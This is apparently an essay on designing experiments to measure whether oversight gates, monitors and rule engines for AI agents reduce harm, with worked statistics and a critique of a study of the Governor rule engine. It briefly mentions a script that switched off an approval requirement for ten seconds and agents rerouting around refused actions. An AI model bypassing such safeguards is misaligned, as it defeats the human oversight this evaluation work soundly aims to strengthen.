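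If four teams get a gate in random order, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 0.042. Three teams, the clearinghouse's minimum, have only six possible orders, so the p-value can't fall below 0.17. If each of the three instead draws its own start from five possible weeks, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 schedules, although two teams may then start in the same week. Another year of data after the gate has started doesn't add any schedules. Chen (2026), in *Randomization inference on cell effects under absorbing treatment onset*, proves that the range of possible start dates, not the length of the series, determines how well such tests detect an effect.

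Requiring longer phases also raises the smallest possible p-value, because it leaves fewer ways to arrange the study. Tanious and Onghena count 455 ways to arrange an ABAB study over 24 measurements if each phase has at least three. In the brain-injury data, the arrangement actually used gave the largest effect of the 455, so p = 1/455. The clearinghouse's minimum of six points in the first phase and five in each of the others would leave only 20 arrangements, so p could be no lower than 1/20.

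Suppose a company switches its gate for reversible actions on and off over ten weeks. It divides the weeks into five pairs and tosses a coin to decide which week of each pair has the gate. Each week, an auditor who doesn't know the schedule examines 500 randomly chosen actions and counts the harmful ones.

| Pair | Gate off | Gate on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
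| 3 | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| 4 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

The differences add up to 17, an average of 3.4 fewer harmful actions per 500 with the gate. If the gate did nothing, each pair would have produced the same two counts however the coin fell, and the coin would have changed only the sign of the difference. The five coin flips have 2⁵ = 32 equally likely outcomes. The largest possible total is 19, when all five differences are positive. The observed total of 17 is the second largest, and every other outcome gives 13 or less. Two of the 32 outcomes therefore give a total of at least 17, so the one-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

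If pair 3 had also favoured the gate, the p-value would have been 1/32, or about 0.031. With only five pairs, one small difference in the wrong direction is enough to push the p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05. A sixth pair with a difference of 4 would bring it down to 2/64, but the company has to fix the number of pairs in advance rather than add one after the first five narrowly missed the threshold.

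The company must also actually randomize. *Power of a randomization test in a single case multiple baseline AB design* stresses that the p-value may be meaningless unless researchers specify the possible start dates beforehand and draw one at random. A company that added its gate after a terrible week can't claim later that it might have chosen any of 20 weeks. (The same objection applies to the figure of 1/455, since Tanious and Onghena chose the set of arrangements themselves, after the study.) Drawing the date at random also prevents the company from starting the gate in response to a bad week.

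A steady trend distorts the estimate, but it doesn't make the test result significant. In the case where incidents fall by 0.5 a week and the gate does nothing, every start date gives an apparent effect of −6, so the real date doesn't stand out and the p-value is 1.

Chen points out that a small p-value shows only that the intervention had some effect on some case at some time. The effect need not be large, lasting or even beneficial in most weeks.

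### Graphs against statistics

Many researchers who use single-case designs judge the results by eye, and behaviour analysts have a long tradition of rejecting statistical tests. They argue that the effect should be obvious in a good ABAB chart, and that an effect only a test can find may be too small to matter.

Experts often disagree about what a chart shows. In *Machine learning to analyze single‐case graphs*, Lanovaz and Hranchuk (2021) gave five experts 1,024 simulated AB graphs. On average, two experts agreed on 75 per cent of them, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. *Generalized Linear Mixed Effects Modeling (GLMM) of Functional Analysis Graphical Construction Elements* cites a study in which behaviour analysts with doctorates judged ten graphs with 63 per cent accuracy. AB is the weakest design, and experts would probably agree more about a clear reversal. Even so,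 the What Works Clearinghouse has reduced the role of visual judgement, a change that *Slope Identification and Decision Making* describes as a clear departure from its earlier standards.

The result of a statistical analysis can depend on the model chosen. Daza describes an experiment in which one person alternated between normal and very short nights. The planned analysis found that lack of sleep raised blood glucose (p = 0.023), but after the researchers revised their model, the effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.66). A randomisation test needs no model of the trend or of how one week depends on the last, so it is the better choice when the company can draw its schedule at random.

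The company should still look at the chart. A test on the averages won't show whether harmful actions began to fall two weeks before the gate started, or whether one bad week accounts for the whole difference. If the company expects a gradual effect, it can test for one by choosing a suitable measure, since *Testing delayed, gradual, and temporary treatment effects in randomized single-case experiments* notes that any measure of the effect can be used. It should choose the measure before seeing the data.

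### Withdrawing a safeguard

Switching off a gate that works will cause harm. In the delegation example, a four-week A phase could cause 24 extra incidents. Customers whose records an agent deletes during that phase will not have agreed to take part in an experiment.

The safest option is often to test an addition. The brain-injury patient still received standard therapy in her A phases. A company can likewise keep its existing gate throughout and add a second reviewer or a new monitor only in the B phases. This measures what the addition contributes, which is what the company needs to know if it doesn't intend to remove the gate.

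The company can also vary the gate's strictness, for example by requiring approval for all deployments in some phases and only for the riskiest half in others. Tanious and Onghena report that some methodologists favour changing-criterion designs for dangerous behaviour, such as self-harm, because they never stop treatment. The result applies only to the range of strictness that the company tried. If reviewing the less risky half prevents 3 incidents a month, reviewing the riskier half may prevent 30 or none.

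The company can also limit the withdrawal of the gate to reversible actions, such as changes on a test server or edits to a table with a working backup. Somebody should first check that the backup restores properly, and that an agent can't use a reversible action to trigger an irreversible one, such as an email to customers. The result applies only to reversible actions, which engineers may well review less carefully than a request to delete a database. The withdrawal may also affect the remaining approvals, because engineers with fewer prompts to answer may be less tired and catch more of the dangerous requests.

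Whatever it withdraws, the company should decide beforehand how much harm would make it restore the gate early. It should also finish with the gate on, as an ABAB design does. Tanious and Onghena quote a textbook that advises against planning an ABA study, partly because the study ends with the participant untreated.

Staggered starts delay protection for some teams but never withdraw it. In the four-team example, the last team waits nine weeks longer than the first. If the company can only install one gate at a time anyway, some teams have to wait, and drawing lots for the order doesn't lengthen the rollout.

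### From one team to others

A well-run single-case study can show that a gate reduced harmful actions in one team, with the engineers, agents and work it had at the time, and that may be all the team needs. The study can't show what the gate would do elsewhere, because the team wasn't chosen at random from a wider population, and a company willing to experiment on its own oversight is probably unusual.

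Replication is the way to find out. Levin (2026), in *Single Case Intervention Research in the Health Sciences*, argues that randomisation and replication together make this kind of research much more credible. Chen and Liang cite a 2005 proposal in special education to call a practice evidence-based only after five acceptable single-case studies, by at least three researchers in three locations, with 20 participants in total. Nobody has shown that these numbers are right for AI agents, but requiring different researchers is sensible because the person who designs a gate is so often the one who evaluates it.

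Replications also need to differ from each other in ways that could affect the result. Four teams that use the same model, report to the same manager and review each other's code provide little evidence about a fifth team at another company. Repeating the test with next year's agents would be more informative, since a gate that catches the mistakes current agents make may be useless against agents that make different ones.

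A statistical model that combines the teams' results can estimate an average effect while letting each team's effect vary, but the average may not describe any of them. If a gate prevents 6 harmful actions a week in each of three teams and adds 6 in a fourth, the average effect is a reduction of 3 a week per team. The fourth team should remove the gate or find out what went wrong, but a company that reported only the average would have no reason to tell it to.

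## Randomising oversight inside a live deployment

If four teams add a gate in random order, there are only 24 possible schedules. A company with hundreds of operators can make thousands of random assignments, because it can randomise by agent action, session or operator. A model update then affects both sides of the comparison equally. The unit the company chooses to randomise largely determines which effect it will measure.

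### Choosing what to randomise

| Each toss covers | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| One agent action | Thousands of tosses | Operators and agents meet both conditions within the hour |
| One session with an agent | The agent works under one condition throughout | Operators still meet both conditions |
| One operator | Habits form under one condition | Operators share code, advice and reviewers |
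| One team | Includes habits and workload that a team shares | Few companies have many teams |
| One time period | Everyone can switch together | One period's effects carry over into the next |

In the earlier example, a company's operators delegate 200 risky actions a week without a gate and 400 with one. 2.5 per cent of the actions are harmful, and the gate stops 60 per cent of those it checks. If the company sends a random half of all actions to the gate, operators might feel partly protected and delegate 300. The 150 actions without the gate would then cause 3.75 incidents and the 150 with it 1.5, so the gate would appear to cut incidents by 60 per cent. This is its direct effect at 300 actions. If many teams of this size were instead randomly assigned to work with or without the gate, those with it would have 4 incidents a week and those without it 5. This 20 per cent fall is the total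 effect. Randomising by action can't show it because every operator has the same mix of gated and ungated actions.

Randomising in small units can also make a gate look less useful than it is. An engineer who learns to recognise a dangerous command while reviewing actions at the gate will also recognise it in actions that skip the gate. If the gate refuses an agent's action, the agent may try another route to the same result, and that attempt may be randomly assigned to skip review. Randomising whole sessions prevents the second problem, but engineers still carry what they learned into later sessions.

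Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, randomly assigned each new conversation on a web platform for the coding agent OpenHands to one variant of the agent. The conversation kept that variant if the user came back later. Across more than 36,000 sessions and 15,000 users, the study compared language models, a visible plan and two memory settings. The choice of model changed users' satisfaction, rated out of five stars, by 6 to 8 per cent, and showing them the agent's plan changed it by about 3 per cent.

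The same user could be shown several variants. This probably did little harm to a comparison of models, because each comparison lasted only two or three weeks and most people who gave ratings did so in a single session. It would matter much more in a test of a gate that works by changing habits over months.

The analysis also treated conversations as independent, but the 1,747 rated sessions came from nearly 1,000 people, about 13 per cent of whom rated more than one. These repeat raters therefore contributed about half of the rated sessions, so the published intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

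Chen and colleagues had ratings for only about 5 per cent of sessions, so they trained a model to predict the rest, then used the rated sessions to correct the model's average error. This narrowed the confidence intervals by about 40 per cent. A company could similarly have a monitor score every action, then use an auditor's judgements of a small random sample to correct the monitor's average error.

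Randomising by smaller units can reduce precision, as advertisers have found with cookies, the files that identify a web browser. Someone with a phone and a laptop may have a cookie in each group of an experiment and see both versions of an advertisement. Facebook (2016) estimated that tests randomised by cookie need two to three times as many people as tests randomised by person for the same statistical power. *What Cookie-Based Advertising Effectiveness Fails to Measure* found that people with cookies in both groups were more engaged and spent more. If oversight were randomised by small units, the heaviest users of agents would similarly meet both versions of a gate most often, and they probably account for a large share of incidents.

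If the company wants to measure how behaviour changes with exposure, it should keep each operator or team in one condition for months. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) gives this reason for keeping YouTube users in the same group, and adds that moving people in and out at random can disorient them. Randomising by team is better when engineers share reviewers or repositories, provided there are enough teams.

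### Micro-randomised trials

A *micro-randomised trial* randomises the same person many times, often hundreds, and measures a short-term outcome after each assignment. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the design with HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages inactive people to walk. Five times a day for 42 days, the app randomised whether to send a suggestion, with a 60 per cent probability of sending one. The outcome was the number of steps the person took in the next 30 minutes. The app never sent a suggestion if the phone's sensors indicated that the person might be driving.

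A company could test a monitor's warnings by having software decide at random, each time a deployment request reaches a reviewer, whether to show the warning. The outcome would be whether the reviewer catches a fault in that request. The software would always show warnings about irreversible actions, just as HeartSteps never sent prompts when the user was in the car, so the trial could not measure how much warnings help with those actions.

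The quantity that such a trial estimates is called the *causal excursion effect*. Leaving out the condition about eligible moments, it is

$$\beta_t=E\big[Y_t(H_t,1)\big]-E\big[Y_t(H_t,0)\big]$$

Here $H_t$ is the sequence of warnings a reviewer has had before request $t$, the 1 or 0 shows whether a warning appears now, and $Y_t$ is the outcome of that request. The effect is therefore that of one more warning on a reviewer with that history. Qian and colleagues explain that a prompt may have a much smaller effect on people who get four a day than on people who get one every other day, because frequent prompts make people stop responding. Similarly, a warning that works well when shown on a fifth of requests may do little once the company shows it on all of them.

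The company can test this by randomising at two levels. It could randomly assign half its reviewers to see warnings on 20 per cent of requests and the other half on 80 per cent, then randomly choose which requests carry a warning. BariFit, a weight-maintenance trial that Qian and colleagues also describe, also randomised at two levels. The researchers randomised each participant's method of setting step goals once, at the start, and randomised activity suggestions five times a day.

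Repeated randomisation balances carryover from earlier warnings but does not remove it. On average, requests with and without a warning follow the same number of earlier warnings, so the comparison is fair. But if a reviewer learns from a warning to check for backups, they will also do better on later requests without warnings, and the comparison will miss that improvement. It will also miss the harm if a reviewer spends ten minutes on a request with a warning and then rushes the next one.

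A long enough trial can show whether the effect of each warning fades. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence*, a trial protocol, describes a plan to check this for reminders to record meals. But the design suits outcomes that occur within minutes or hours. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing designs, recommends other kinds of trial for questions about the effects of weeks or months of treatment.

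### Switchback experiments

A *switchback experiment* puts everyone in the same condition at once and randomises which condition applies in each period. Technology companies use it when people in one condition affect people in the other. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company with a new pricing algorithm. If only some drivers use it, their behaviour affects the rest, so the company switches a whole city between the old and new prices. For the same reason, a company whose engineers share one codebase might switch its rule engine on and off for everyone.

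The main difference from the alternating designs of single-case research is an explicit rule for carryover. Suppose each condition's influence lasts for $m$ more weeks. A week then counts towards the estimate only if the same condition was also in force for the previous $m$ weeks. The estimate over $T$ weeks is

$$\hat\tau=\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}Y_t\left(\frac{\text{On}_t}{P(\text{On}_t=1)}-\frac{\text{Off}_t}{P(\text{Off}_t=1)}\right)$$

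where $\text{On}_t$ is 1 if the engine was on from week $t-m$ to week $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\text{Off}_t$ is the same for weeks without it. Dividing by the probabilities gives more weight to weeks that were unlikely to qualify.

For twelve weeks and a two-week carryover, Bojinov and colleagues show that it is best to toss a fair coin at the start of weeks 1, 5, 7 and 9. More tosses would leave fewer weeks that qualify, while fewer tosses would provide fewer independent comparisons. (Their standard of "best" is the smallest error in the worst case.)

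Suppose there are 12 incidents in a normal week and 6 in a week with the engine, and the tosses come up on, off, off, on. Weeks 3, 4, 11 and 12 qualify as "on" weeks, each with probability ½, and weeks 7 and 8 qualify as "off" weeks, each with probability ¼. The estimate is

$$\hat\tau=\frac{4\times 2\times 6-2\times 4\times 12}{10}=-4.8$$

The true effect is −6. If all four tosses had turned the engine on, the estimate would have been +19.2, because there would have been no weeks without the engine to subtract. The formula's estimates average to the true effect over the 16 possible schedules, but with so few tosses a single estimate is nearly useless. The company could instead compare plain averages of the qualifying weeks, which gives −6 for the actual tosses, but this would not work if all four tosses had turned the engine on, because there would be no weeks without it to compare.

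Switchbacks work best when carryover is short. If the effects of a rule engine last an hour, a company can randomise hundreds of times in a few weeks. If engineers take two months to change their habits, a two-year experiment can randomise only ten times. Bojinov and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate becomes too variable to be useful when carryover lasts nearly as long as the experiment.

Overestimating how long carryover lasts is safer than underestimating it. In one simulation, the true effect was 9 and carryover lasted two periods. Assuming three periods still gave an average estimate of 9, although the variance was about 50 per cent higher. Assuming one period gave an average of 6, and more data would not have corrected the error.

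If the company has several separate teams, it can switch the engine on and off for each on its own random schedule, as in *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025). A model update will then usually reach some teams while the engine is on and others while it is off. But no team keeps the engine on long enough for the company to see what happens in the sixth month of use.

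### Stepped-wedge rollouts

A *stepped-wedge* trial is a multiple-baseline design with more teams. Teams adopt the gate in random order, usually several at each step, until all of them have it. Since no team gives up the gate, its effects can't carry over into later periods without it, and teams have time to develop new habits.

The gate's effect may change during the rollout. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two patterns in software experiments. A novelty effect fades as people lose interest in something new, while a primacy effect grows as they get used to it. Either can badly bias the usual analysis, which assumes that the gate has the same effect every month.

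Suppose every team would have 10 incidents a month without a gate. The gate prevents 1 incident in a team's first month of using it and 4 in the second, when engineers have learned to use it well. An early group of teams adopts the gate in month 2 and a late group in month 3.

| Incidents per team | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Late group | 10 | 10 | 9 |

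A regression with a term for each group, a term for each month and one constant effect of the gate estimates that effect as +0.5, so the gate appears to cause harm even though it prevented incidents in every month. The regression averages two comparisons. When the early group adopts the gate, its incidents fall by 1 while the late group's stay the same, so the first comparison correctly gives −1. When the late group adopts it, that group's incidents also fall by 1, but the early group's fall by 3 because its engineers are still improving, so the second comparison gives +2.

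A fading effect causes the opposite error. If the gate prevented 3 incidents in the first month and 1 in the second, the same regression would give −4, a larger reduction than in either month.

The company can avoid this by comparing new adopters only with teams that have not started yet, and by estimating a separate effect for each month since adoption. But once the last team has the gate, the company has no teams without it left to compare against. In the example, the company can't estimate the effect in the second month, because the early group reaches its second month just as the late group adopts the gate. To estimate the effect in the sixth month, the company has to make some teams wait more than six months for the gate.

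### Measuring what operators have learned

Suppose a company keeps half its operators behind a gate for six months and finds that the gate's benefit has shrunk. Reviewers may have become less careful, or the agents may now make mistakes that are harder to spot. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe a method for separating these explanations. They developed it for Google's search advertisements, to find out whether people shown more or worse advertisements learn to ignore them. Such learning was often small compared with the immediate effect of changing the advertisements, which itself varied with the season and with other updates to the system. They found it "basically impossible" to correct for this variation with a statistical model.

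They solved this by showing both groups the same advertisements after months of different ones. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what the groups had experienced before. They also compared the groups under identical conditions before the experiment, to check that they started out alike.

To apply this to a gate, suppose a company randomly assigns 20 operators to review at a gate for six months and another 20 to work without one. It then has all 40 review at the same gate and, in the first two weeks, plants the same 20 harmful proposals in each operator's queue, so each group faces 400 planted proposals. The operators who had already spent six months at a gate catch 280 (70 per cent), and those who had worked without one catch 328 (82 per cent).

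The estimated loss is 12 percentage points. Its 95 per cent interval is

$$0.12\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times0.30}{400}+\frac{0.82\times0.18}{400}}$$

or about 6 to 18 points. This treats the 400 cases as independent, but careful operators will tend to catch many of their 20 and careless ones few. If the correlation between two cases reviewed by the same operator is 0.05, the interval widens to about 4 to 20 points.

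The 12-point loss raises the share of harmful proposals that reviewers miss from 18 to 30 per cent. With the same proposals, two-thirds more harmful actions would get through.

Both groups now have the same gate, agents and planted cases, so the difference has to come from the operators' histories. The long-gated operators may have lost skill or grown tired of reviewing, or the newly gated ones may be unusually alert in their first fortnight. In each case, a company that plans to keep its gate should expect a catch rate nearer to 70 per cent than 82. The long-gated operators should not have seen planted cases during the six months, because the practice would have given them an advantage.

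Hohnhold and colleagues also found a way to track users' learning as it happens. Each day they drew a random sample from a large pool of users who normally saw the standard advertisements, and showed that sample the new ones for that day only. They then compared the sample with users who saw the new advertisements every day, to measure how much those users had learned so far. Learning was fast at first and then levelled off. Partly because of such studies, Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

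The same daily comparison could work for a gate, but only at a company with many operators. With 20 ungated operators and two drawn each day, each would work with the gate about every two weeks and would soon stop being new to it.

### How many actions a trial needs

Serious incidents are rare, so even a very effective gate can be hard to evaluate. Suppose 1 in 1,000 actions causes serious harm, and a company wants to detect a fall to 1 in 2,000. For an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result at the two-sided 5 per cent level, the number of actions needed in each group is approximately

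$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

With $p_1$ = 0.001 and $p_2$ = 0.0005, this gives about 47,000 actions per group. The company would expect about 47 serious incidents in one group and 24 in the other. If its agents take 400 risky actions a week, the trial would last four and a half years.

That figure holds only if actions are independent. If the company randomises clusters, such as teams or operators, it must multiply $n$ by the *design effect*, $1+(k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number of actions in each cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two actions in the same cluster. For clusters of 1,000 actions and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is about 11, so each group needs about 517,000 actions, or 517 clusters.

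Collecting more actions from the same teams hardly helps. If the correlation between actions within a team is 0.01, a team never provides more information than 100 independent actions, however many actions are collected from it. The trial would need at least 470 teams per group, which rules out randomising by team at nearly any company.

A correlation of 0.01 is high for such a rare outcome. It means that the standard deviation of the clusters' harm rates is about three times the average rate, as can happen when most teams have almost no serious incidents and a few have many. If the standard deviation equals the average, the correlation is 0.001 and the design effect is only 2. The company should estimate the correlation from its own records before deciding that a trial is impossible, although a good estimate will require many incidents.

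A trial that measures a more common outcome needs a much smaller sample. If auditors judge 2.5 per cent of actions harmful, detecting a fall to 1.25 per cent takes about 1,840 actions per group, before any allowance for clustering. Detecting a drop in the catch rate from 82 to 70 per cent takes about 195 seeded cases per group. Neither outcome directly measures serious harm, and a gate that halves ordinary mistakes may have no effect on rare disasters. But a trial with enough data on ordinary mistakes is usually more informative than one that records two disasters in one group and one in the other.

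### When people avoid the randomisation

Random assignment makes groups comparable only if people accept their assignments. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had trouble with this when measuring how much AI tools speed up experienced software developers. Its first experiment, in early 2025, found that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. In August 2025 it began a second experiment, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one.

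METR (2026) reports that more developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and that 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the refusals.

The returning developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI (95 per cent interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). New recruits took an estimated 4 per cent less time (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because AI would have helped most with the people and tasks that were missing, but it describes its data as very weak evidence about the size of the change.

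Holding back tasks before randomisation undermines a trial less than abandoning them afterwards. If developers never submit a task, the two groups remain comparable, but the result applies only to the tasks they did submit. Some developers also left tasks unfinished after METR had assigned those tasks to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. The groups may then no longer be comparable, because the tasks finished without AI may be the easier ones.

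In a trial of an approval gate, engineers might keep urgent deployments out for fear of delay, though a gate may do the most good and the most harm there. They might also take a task away from the agent and do it by hand if it is assigned to the gate. Suppose each group has 1,000 tasks, 20 of which would cause an incident, and the gate stops none of them. If engineers do half of the dangerous tasks in the gated group by hand and make the same mistakes, the agents' logs will show 10 incidents with the gate and 20 without it. A company relying on those logs would conclude that the gate halved incidents, even though each group had 20.

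The company should therefore enrol every task automatically, randomly assign its condition only after the operator has committed to it, and track it until it ends, no matter who finishes it. It should compare tasks by their assigned condition, even if the operator ignored it. If engineers give up dangerous work altogether because of the gate, the avoided incidents rightly count towards the gate's total effect in this comparison, and the company can weigh them against the lost work.

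METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and randomising by developer. Randomising by developer would ease some of the problems with task choice, but it would make the estimate less precise, and even more developers might refuse to take part if they could lose access to AI for the whole study. A company can require its engineers to participate, but it can't assume they will comply. At Manji's startup, a script switched off the approval requirement for ten seconds, so a trial there would have needed a record of which actions went through approval.

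## Checking one before-and-after study: Governor

Deng's 2026 study of Governor, a rule engine for AI agents, compared the four days before Governor started with the first four days after, without randomisation. Deng published enough detail for others to check the result.

Governor works inside DunCrew, an agent system that runs on the user's computer. Deng labels each step of a run as exploring (such as reading files or searching the web), executing, planning or verifying. When the sequence of labels matches a rule, Governor adds a short warning to the text the model reads before its next step. For instance, after 12 exploration steps in a row, Governor warns the agent to stop and find a completely different approach. Governor doesn't block anything, and the agent can ignore the warning.

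| | Before Governor | With Governor |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | 27–30 March | 31 March–3 April |
| Runs | 101 | 246 |
| Successful runs | 88.1% | 94.3% |
| Average tokens per run | 275,000 | 154,000 |
| Average steps per run | 22.2 | 14.0 |

The success rate rose by 6.2 percentage points and token use fell by 44 per cent. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token.

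Deng took some sensible precautions. The agent's prompts stayed frozen for all eight days, which rules out prompt changes, a common confounder, and Deng reports that every run used the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus. Deng also acknowledges that the tasks, the user's behaviour or other parts of the system may have changed, that all the data come from one system, and that a randomised test would be stronger evidence.

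### Recalculating the result

The percentages correspond to 89 successes in 101 runs and 232 in 246. The usual 95 per cent interval for the difference is

$$0.943-0.881\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.881\times0.119}{101}+\frac{0.943\times0.057}{246}}$$

or about −0.8 to 13.1 points. This formula relies on a normal approximation, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found to give intervals that are too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred results. They recommend the Wilson interval for a single success rate. Combining the Wilson intervals for the two periods gives a range from just above zero to 14.3 points, so the choice of method decides whether the interval includes zero.

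A chi-square test gives the same borderline answer. It measures how far the counts are from what equal success rates would produce:

$$\chi^2=\frac{N\left(|ad-bc|-N/2\right)^2}{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}$$

Here $a$ = 89 and $b$ = 12 are the successes and failures before Governor, $c$ = 232 and $d$ = 14 are those with it, and $N$ = 347. The result is 3.12, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. Subtracting $N/2$ is the Yates correction, which makes the test more conservative; without it, the result is 3.96, just above the threshold. Governor uses the corrected version to judge its own rules, and by that standard the improvement is not significant. If one of the 12 failures before Governor had been a success, the uncorrected result would have been 2.90, also below the threshold.

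These calculations treat the runs as independent, but the runs all came from one user, who probably did several in a row on the same project. If runs come in batches of five, with a correlation of 0.2 between runs in a batch, the design effect is 1.8 and the first interval widens to about −3 to 15 points. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard adjustment for clustering also gives intervals that are too narrow in small samples, so using it here would not make the result reliable.

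Governor may still have had an effect. The best single estimate of the change between the two periods remains a gain of 6 points, but it is harder to work out how much of that change came from Governor.

### More runs, and shorter ones

The baseline period ran from Friday to Monday and the period with Governor from Tuesday to Friday, so only the baseline included a weekend. People may well use an agent differently at weekends. Microsoft AI's *It's About Time* (2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. TechRadar's *AI chatbots are now integrated 'into the full texture of human life'* reports that programming peaked on weekdays in those conversations, while gaming rose at weekends. Those are averages over many people, and one DunCrew user may have had different habits.

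The number of runs also rose, from about 25 a day to 62. Multiplying the runs by their average token use gives about 28 million tokens before Governor and 38 million with it. Total use therefore rose by 36 per cent, even though the average run used 44 per cent less. Perhaps the user started handing over smaller jobs, or split large jobs into several runs. Either change would reduce the average and could also raise the success rate. It would be a mediator if Governor encouraged it, and a confounder if the user's work just happened to be different that week.

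The token saving came mostly from shorter runs, since tokens per step fell by only about 11 per cent. Governor is meant to shorten runs by interrupting pointless exploration, but easier tasks would shorten them too. Deng could check for this by rating the difficulty of all 347 tasks from the original requests, without looking at the dates or how the runs went.

The figures for length also need correcting or explaining. Deng reports that the average run fell 37 per cent, from 22.2 steps to 14.0, which gives an overall average of 16.4 when weighted by the number of runs. Elsewhere in the study, failed runs average 7.1 steps and successful ones 8.8, or about 8.7 overall. The two overall averages should match. Deng may have counted steps in two different ways, but until that is clear, the fall is hard to interpret. Deng also mentions that a single user runs about ten tasks a day, far below the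 43 runs a day in the data. One task may produce several runs, or those eight days may have been unusually busy.

The study also compares the agent's built-in error recovery alone, which had a success rate of 89.6 per cent, with error recovery plus Governor, which had 94.3 per cent. Deng calls this comparison controlled, but the success rate and token use for the combination are identical to those for the whole period with Governor. The comparison therefore seems to regroup the same runs. It adds no control for when the runs took place, so it does not solve the workload problem.

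### What changed inside the agent

An agent that learns can change even when its prompts are frozen. FatBy's *DunCrew*, the system's project page, describes the agent as "self-evolving". The agent saves memories and turns recoveries from errors into hints for later runs. ecosyste.ms' *DunCrew* (2026), a copy of the page saved on 25 March, already lists these features, so they were probably active throughout the study. By the time Governor started, the agent could have been drawing on lessons from 101 recent runs, so some improvement would be unsurprising even without any warnings.

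The model may have changed as well. OpenRouter's *Qwen3.6 Plus Preview* (2026) dates the preview's release to 30 March, the day before Governor started. Deng may have had earlier access through Alibaba's own service, so this doesn't contradict the claim that every run used Qwen3.6 Plus. But Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.6-plus* equates the standard version with a snapshot dated 2 April, in the middle of the period with Governor. If the service moved users from one version to the other under the same name, the model changed even though Deng's settings didn't. If DunCrew logged the exact version returned with each response, those logs would show whether this happened.

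Governor itself was designed to change. After every 50 runs, it compares success rates with and without each rule's warning, then tightens or loosens the rule. Deng describes changes between the first version and the fourth but doesn't date them. For example, the number of consecutive exploration steps that triggers a warning rose from 8 to 12, and a rule against runs of 12 steps or more was disabled.

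The published counts suggest that some of this happened during the four days being evaluated. The exploration rule fired in 146 runs. At its final threshold it needs at least 12 steps to fire, yet the rule against long runs fired in only 43 runs. So either the final version wasn't in use throughout, or the two rules weren't both logged throughout. The first version doesn't fit the counts either, because a third rule fired in 50 runs, and Deng says it almost never fired at its original threshold. The 94.3 per cent is probably an average over several versions of Governor, and the study doesn't show which version would produce it again.

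### Why runs with warnings did better

At least one rule fired in 193 of the 246 runs with Governor, and 96.4 per cent of those 193 runs succeeded. No rule fired in the other 53 runs, and 86.8 per cent of them succeeded. Deng presents this gap as evidence in Governor's favour. It looks persuasive because warnings go to runs that seem to be in trouble, and one might expect those runs to fail more often.

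But a run has to last long enough to trigger a rule, and the runs in which no rule fired averaged only 5.6 steps. A run that fails at step 4 almost always falls in the group without warnings, however good the warnings are. Deng notices that the failures in this group came in the first few steps, before any rule could fire, but still counts the gap between the groups as a finding about Governor.

Epidemiologists call this *immortal time bias*. Immortal time is a period in a study when someone cannot have the outcome, only because of how the researchers defined the groups. Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025), in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, explain it by asking whether winning a Nobel Prize makes scientists live longer. If researchers follow scientists from the day they publish a great discovery, anyone who later wins must have survived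 until the award, and a scientist who dies the year after publication counts as a non-winner. Winners would therefore live longer on average even if the prize did nothing for their health.

The bias can be large enough to produce an apparent benefit where none exists. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. The version with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, meaning that the outcome occurred in treated patients at little more than half the rate in the comparison group. When the researchers aligned the start of follow-up as a trial would, the ratio was 1.12, with an interval that included no effect.

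The same thing happens with a useless warning. Suppose 10 of 100 runs fail in the first few steps, 30 finish successfully before any rule can fire, and 60 last long enough to get a warning. Three of those 60 fail, as they would have without the warning. The success rate is 95 per cent (57/60) with a warning and 75 per cent (30/40) without one, a 20-point gap that comes entirely from how the runs were sorted.

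Deng's discussion of individual rules shows how easy it is to misread these rates. All 43 runs that triggered the rule against long runs succeeded, and Deng takes this as confirmation that the rule was unnecessary, because long runs usually succeed anyway. Deng calls the exploration rule the most valuable, and 98.6 per cent of the runs that triggered it succeeded. But those runs could just as well be of a kind that usually succeeds without the rule.

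Governor could make this mistake automatically. Its own corrected chi-square test gives 5.4 when applied to the 193 runs with warnings and the 53 without, well above the threshold. If the automatic adjustment compares runs this way, it may tighten rules that have no effect.

Measuring from the warning onward doesn't fully solve the problem. Yang and colleagues show that dropping the immortal time from the analysis leaves the groups different, because one still contains only survivors. The comparison group also has to consist of runs that reached the point where a warning would have been issued.

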